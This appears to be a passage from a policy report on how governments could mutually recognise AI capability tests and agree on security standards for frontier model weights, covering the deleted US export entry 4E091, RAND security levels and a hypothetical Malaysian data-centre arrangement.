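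Both figures are correct. A's is a better guide if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and B's is better if one failure would alert the defender. An agreed method could require both figures. The two governments would then be arguing about how attackers operate, which their security services know something about.

Suppose they agree to use A's measure. The result is still uncertain, because 100 tasks are only a sample of what a hacker might try. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be

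1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.097

or almost 10 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%, so A can't be sure that the model is above 50%. With 400 tasks, the range would narrow to about 53% to 63%. A method that leaves the number of tasks open therefore invites another dispute.

The governments may also disagree about policy. Suppose B raises its threshold to 70% because it believes the model will help defenders more than attackers, while A stays at 50%. Both now accept the result of 58%, but only A requires safeguards.

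For some risks this is harmless. Canada and a country with longer copyright terms can apply different rules to a request for Eliot's poem without harming each other. With hacking, however, a criminal who uses the model in B can attack a hospital in A, so A's stricter threshold gives it little protection. Matching control lists have the same weakness when one government licenses a sale that the other would refuse.

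A duty to give notice would help. If a test result crossed A's threshold, B would have to tell A before release, and the two would consult for a fixed period, much as members of the missile regime consult before making a sale that another member has refused. B could still let the company release the model, but A would have time to warn its hospitals and use the test results to decide which software to repair first.

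This becomes harder if A is the United States, because B doesn't know the American threshold. Washington could probably disclose it more easily to Britain, Canada and Australia, with which it already shares intelligence, than to Kenya or Singapore. Alternatively, every participant could report all results above a common figure set well below any likely danger threshold. The reports would include many harmless models, but no government would have to reveal its own threshold.

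### Secret tests and access to models

To repeat a test, an institute needs to know what the test contains. But a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain instructions useful for making one. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued for being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and successful jailbreaks. Canada's institute has another reason for secrecy that applies even to harmless questions. If developers can train a model on the questions, the model's score no longer shows what it can do.

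Two institutes could compare secret tests without exchanging them by each running its own test on the same older published models and sharing only the scores. If both tests ranked the models in a similar order, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's result on a new model. This would be weaker evidence than repeating each other's tests, because tests that give similar results for weak models can give different results for a strong one.

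Developers worry about whom they give access to their models. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI with Google's support, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish evaluators who can only question a model and read its answers from those who can inspect its inner workings. Deeper access allows better tests but creates more risk. Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the test. They studied private evaluators, but a foreign government's institute would raise many of the same problems, and a developer might also suspect it of working for that government's spies.

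Mutual recognition would reduce this risk, because a developer could open its model to one institute instead of ten. But the developer could also choose the most lenient institute. Even if nobody asks it to, an institute may put less effort into bringing out the abilities of a national champion's model. The gap of almost ten points on the 2024 reading test shows how much differences in effort can change a result without anyone breaking a rule.

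The agreement could guard against this by letting any participant repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. A state that found a suspicious pattern could stop recognising the other state's results in that field. But repeat tests require access to the model, which the EU, unusually, can demand by law. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement, so the EU would need one before it could share much of what it learned.

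Adan and colleagues argue that participants in joint tests should get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work. A recognition agreement could achieve this by requiring a state that tests a model to let partner institutes take part in some of its test runs. Without this requirement, Kenya and Canada would receive more results than they do now but still be unable to check them. Most leading developers are American, so the requirement would depend mainly on the US government, which currently has no duty to share even its own results.

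## Agreeing on how to protect model weights

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but that helps little if someone then steals its weights, because a thief can run the model on other computers and train away its safeguards. A state can protect its own developers' weights without anyone's agreement, but in the protection game terrorists look for the least protected target. States with leading models therefore have a reason to agree on a minimum standard, and so does any state whose data centres store another country's models.

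### Why weights fit export lists badly

Control lists suit objects that someone ships. A refrigerator for quantum research crosses a border in a crate, a customs officer can open the crate, and the seller has one refrigerator fewer afterwards. Model weights are a file. If a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, the file fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, could send it abroad in

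8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The original stays where it was, so the developer may never notice the theft.

A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights. When BIS proposed to control weights in 2025, it argued that a terrorist group with a single copy could permanently have the model's full abilities, and that further copies would be hard to stop. A thief with one set of weights can make as many copies as he likes, unlike a chip smuggler, who has to smuggle more chips to increase the supply.

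A licence requirement also applies only to companies that choose to export, so it doesn't constrain people who steal weights. Adding model weights to a control list can therefore regulate only the legitimate copies, through rules on where a developer may store them and how well it must guard them.

Some developers want everyone to have a copy of their model weights. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. A developer can attach conditions to a published model, but has little power to enforce them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

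### Entry 4E091

The United States has tried once to put weights on its control list. Entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability because developers decide on it before training and more of it generally produces a better model. BIS left out smaller models because copies already existed around the world.

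The notes to the entry explain how to count. In a simple network, each weight needs about six operations for each item of training data, two to produce an answer and four to correct the weight afterwards. A model that used all of its trillion weights on every item would therefore reach the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 trillion items

where an item of text is a short word or part of one. Developers could also have stayed below the threshold by distilling a small model from a large one. To prevent this, the entry added the large model's training to the total if its answers accounted for more than a tenth of the small model's training and its weights were unpublished.

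The entry required a licence for every destination, but exempted most transfers to companies in the United States and its 18 closest partners. A company based in one of those countries could also store weights elsewhere, outside China and other embargoed countries, if the site met certain security conditions. BIS would presume that it should refuse licences for companies based anywhere else. The rule exempted the regular foreign employees of American and partner companies, and it did not restrict remote use of a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered both foreign employees and remote use.

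Published weights needed no licence. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of published models to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks, and it knew of no published model above the threshold. The exemption looks absurd in some cases. For example, a developer that would probably have been refused a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian hospital could have posted them online for anyone, including the hospital, to download.

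The exemption had a second part, which followed from the same reasoning. An unpublished model dropped off the list once someone published an equally capable one, since nobody would bother to steal it. If a developer published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, an unpublished one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The threshold could rise in this way, but it had no corresponding way to fall. That was a flaw, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Between 2012 and 2023 the amount they needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report. If that continued, then by November 2026, 22 months after the rule, a developer could match the ability of a threshold model with

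10²⁶ ÷ 2^(22/8) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

and stay well outside the control.

The entry was never tested in practice. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, or from January 2026 for some provisions, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before the May date, the Commerce Department abandoned the rule by press release. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge the risk themselves, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked GAO in November 2025 to determine the press release's legal status. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted 4E091 along with most of the rest and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

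Industry and foreign governments objected mainly to the chip quotas, so the end of 4E091 is weak evidence about whether a list entry for weights could work. The chip controls have a successor, but Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule includes no new control on weights.

### Five levels of protection

Many people who work on protecting model weights now start by considering who might attack, rather than how to control what crosses borders. In 2024 RAND, the American research organisation, proposed five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection that would probably defeat attackers of a certain strength.

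| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
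| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for attackers of different strengths. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, steal an engineer's password, bribe or threaten an employee, break into a building, or tamper with equipment before its delivery. A developer that puts all its effort into blocking one kind of attack mostly diverts capable attackers to another.

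The lower levels are mostly good ordinary practice, but the top two change how a company works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to *algorithmic insights*, the know-how that makes models better. They found that protecting these at SL4 and SL5 could require rooms shielded to stop radio signals leaking, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without a government's help. They expect weights to be easier to guard, since a company can keep them on a few secured servers, whereas know-how sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. A company might therefore reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its know-how.

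According to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the web page of a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practice among leading developers falls short of SL5, the top of the scale. The project expects that, without a change of course, developers will still fall short when AI can automate much AI research. It exists to promote SL5, so it has some reason to stress the gap, but nobody with a rival estimate seems to argue that any company could withstand a determined operation by a major power. It is harder to tell which companies have reached SL3, because they seldom publish audits that would let outsiders judge.

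The Task Force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A first draft of an SL5 standard, published in 2026, concentrates on work that takes longer than six months, such as constructing suitable buildings, ordering special hardware and building up the necessary staff. According to the draft, work has to begin now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft is a proposal that no developer has to follow.

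### What binds developers now

The EU's AI Act imposes the firmest legal duty, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model weaker than one already published. The US rule 4E091 has nearly the same exemption, which suggests that regulators in both places saw little point in protecting a model when a stronger one is public.

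California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. New York enacted a similar law that December. California can penalise a company for not following its framework, but the law doesn't specify how strong the framework's protections must be.

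Companies' policies go into more detail. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to protect its weights from non-state attackers, but said it did not aim to stop the most sophisticated states or insiders. A company can change its policy at any time, however. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced series of open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and that outsiders can't verify whether such frameworks work.

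| Source of the duty | Who has to comply | What it requires for weights | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | "Adequate" protection | The European Commission |
| California's law | Large developers above 10²⁶ operations | A published plan, which they must follow | The state's attorney general |
| Company policies | The company itself | Whatever the company chooses | Usually nobody outside |
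| Entry 4E091 (deleted) | Anyone exporting unpublished weights above the threshold | A licence, or storage under set conditions | BIS |

Two governments cannot use any of these to determine whether a developer in one country is as secure as a developer in the other. One office could read "adequate" as SL2 and another as SL4.

### What an international standard would need

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American schemes for getting companies to follow security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The schemes that worked had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or benefits that made compliance worthwhile. Where one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

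All seven schemes operate within one country, where Congress or a federal agency can settle arguments. An international scheme would have no such authority. It probably shouldn't try to create one, because a new body that decided by consensus would give every member a veto again. Governments could do without one if they agreed on a scale, inspectors and a benefit.

RAND's security levels could serve as the scale, because they are defined by the attackers a site can withstand and leave the choice of defenses open. A French site and a Japanese one could reach SL3 by different means. But someone has to translate each level into measurable requirements, and governments would disagree over that translation, much as they do over the wording of a control list entry.

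The *inspectors* would be harder to agree on. The nearest precedent is the conditions attached to 4E091, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. They required a storage site to have a yearly certificate from an assessor accredited under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. That was acceptable for an American rule, but another government might not want an American-approved firm inspecting its companies, and Washington wouldn't rely on a foreign firm it had never vetted. Mitch and colleagues' strictest model includes government penetration tests, in which officials try to break in. Close allies could run these together, but the United States and China could hardly let each other practise breaking in.

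The *benefit* has to be worth the trouble. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches, and their ratings show what happens when it isn't:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | How well it avoids burdening industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation to sell to government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
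| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. An industry certificate would be easiest to use across borders, because companies from several countries can join without a treaty. But of the three approaches that enforce common standards, it offers the weakest reason to comply. Authorisation to sell to government looks like the most promising model for an agreement between governments. It grants access to something valuable and withdraws it from those who don't meet the standard, and no state has to accept another's authority.

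Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer. A country that wants American chips could accept inspections of the sites that house them. The American deals with the Gulf already combine chips with security conditions, but Washington also gave the UAE better access for reasons unrelated to those conditions. If a government can earn the chips by investing or by helping in a war, it has less reason to pay for guards and audits. The offer also means little to a state that doesn't need American chips, and Washington wouldn't give China chips in return for better security, because it fears the Chinese army would use them.

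### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose an American developer wants to store its weights in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur to serve customers in South-East Asia. Under 4E091, whether it needed a licence depended on who ran the site. An American cloud company could have stored the weights without one if it met the security conditions. Storing them with a Malaysian company would have required a licence, which BIS would have presumed it should refuse. Since November 2026 the control list has had no entry for the weights, but a Malaysian company needs a licence for the advanced chips that run them, so American export rules now restrict the chips more explicitly than the weights.

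Under a weight security agreement, Malaysia and the United States would first have to decide how much protection the model needs. If tests show that it would help a criminal gang a great deal but add little to what a state can already do, SL3 is a sensible choice. If a leading intelligence service would gain from stealing it, the model needs SL4 or SL5.

The site then has to keep thieves out and the weights in. The old American conditions required guards or alarms with a response time of 15 minutes. That is useful against a burglar, but the copy in the earlier calculation took only 13. The more important condition concerned how quickly data could leave. The operator had to limit the output of every connection to the weights, and any connection fast enough to leak the whole file in six months had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that speed is

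10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

which is roughly the text a chatbot sends to 200 people at once. Any commercial service would exceed it, so the site would depend on the interface letting out answers and nothing else. An inspector could test that without reading a single weight.

Malaysia and the United States could each send an inspector and require both signatures. A Malaysian court could still order the operator to hand over its machines, so the two countries would also have to protect the developer against theft by the host government. The 2025 conditions required a plan to prevent the seizure of chips. An agreement could go further by having Malaysia promise to consult Washington before any seizure and by letting the developer erase the weights immediately.

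In return, Malaysia could receive a standing licence for chips at approved sites. If inspectors found a fault, the operator would get a deadline to correct it. An operator that missed the deadline would lose new shipments, and finally the model. Mitch and colleagues describe similar graduated penalties in their government-enforced model. But removing the model can't restore the original position, because no inspector can prove that nobody kept a copy. The penalties therefore have to apply when inspectors find weak security, without waiting for evidence of theft.

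Each additional site also adds risk. If ten sites each had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Hosting a model that needs SL5 in Malaysia probably wouldn't work at all, because Malaysia would need staff vetted to a standard that Washington trusts and secure buildings that take years to construct. Governments that want to host the most dangerous models would have to become close intelligence partners first. Other countries could still use those models remotely while the weights stayed in their home country.

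### Incumbents, open weights and secrets

Security costs money, so a strict standard could protect large companies from competition as well as protecting weights from thieves. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules can be a barrier for small firms, and recommend requirements proportionate to a firm's risk and capacity. Scaling requirements to risk is safer than scaling them to capacity, because a small company with an extremely dangerous model is as attractive to a thief as a large one, and perhaps easier to rob. Tying the required security level to the model would spare most small firms the strictest rules, since few of them train anything better than the best published model. A small firm that did would face high costs, though it might rent space in a secure data centre instead of building one. Governments should be more wary of letting leading developers write the certification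 requirements, because those companies could choose requirements that they already meet and newcomers don't.

Protecting weights is still useful when other models' weights are openly released, but only while the best unpublished model is ahead of the best published one. 4E091 and the EU's code both reflect this by exempting models that published ones have overtaken. If the lead is a few months, defenders get a few months to repair the software flaws that the model can find. Whether this justifies SL5 depends on how large the lead remains and how much damage a model could do during it. A developer that plans to publish its weights should also protect them until then, since it may still decide against publication after the final tests.

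Inspections can expose secrets, and the risk depends on where inspectors go. Weights are easier to keep secret than know-how, because an inspector can check locks, logs and outgoing traffic without opening the file. Know-how leaks through conversations and visible screens. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level. An agreement should therefore send inspectors to the sites that store weights and keep them out of the offices where researchers work. Such an agreement would not protect know-how, and a rival who obtains enough of it can train a similar model without stealing any weights.

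Even a visit to a storage site shows an inspector where the defences are. Allies may accept that risk, but rivals probably won't. Rivals could instead agree on a scale of security levels, inspect their own developers and tell each other which level each site has reached. Neither could check the other's claim. Each would have some reason to make its claim true, because weaker security would leave its own models easier to steal, but its rival would also suffer some of the harm if a terrorist stole them.
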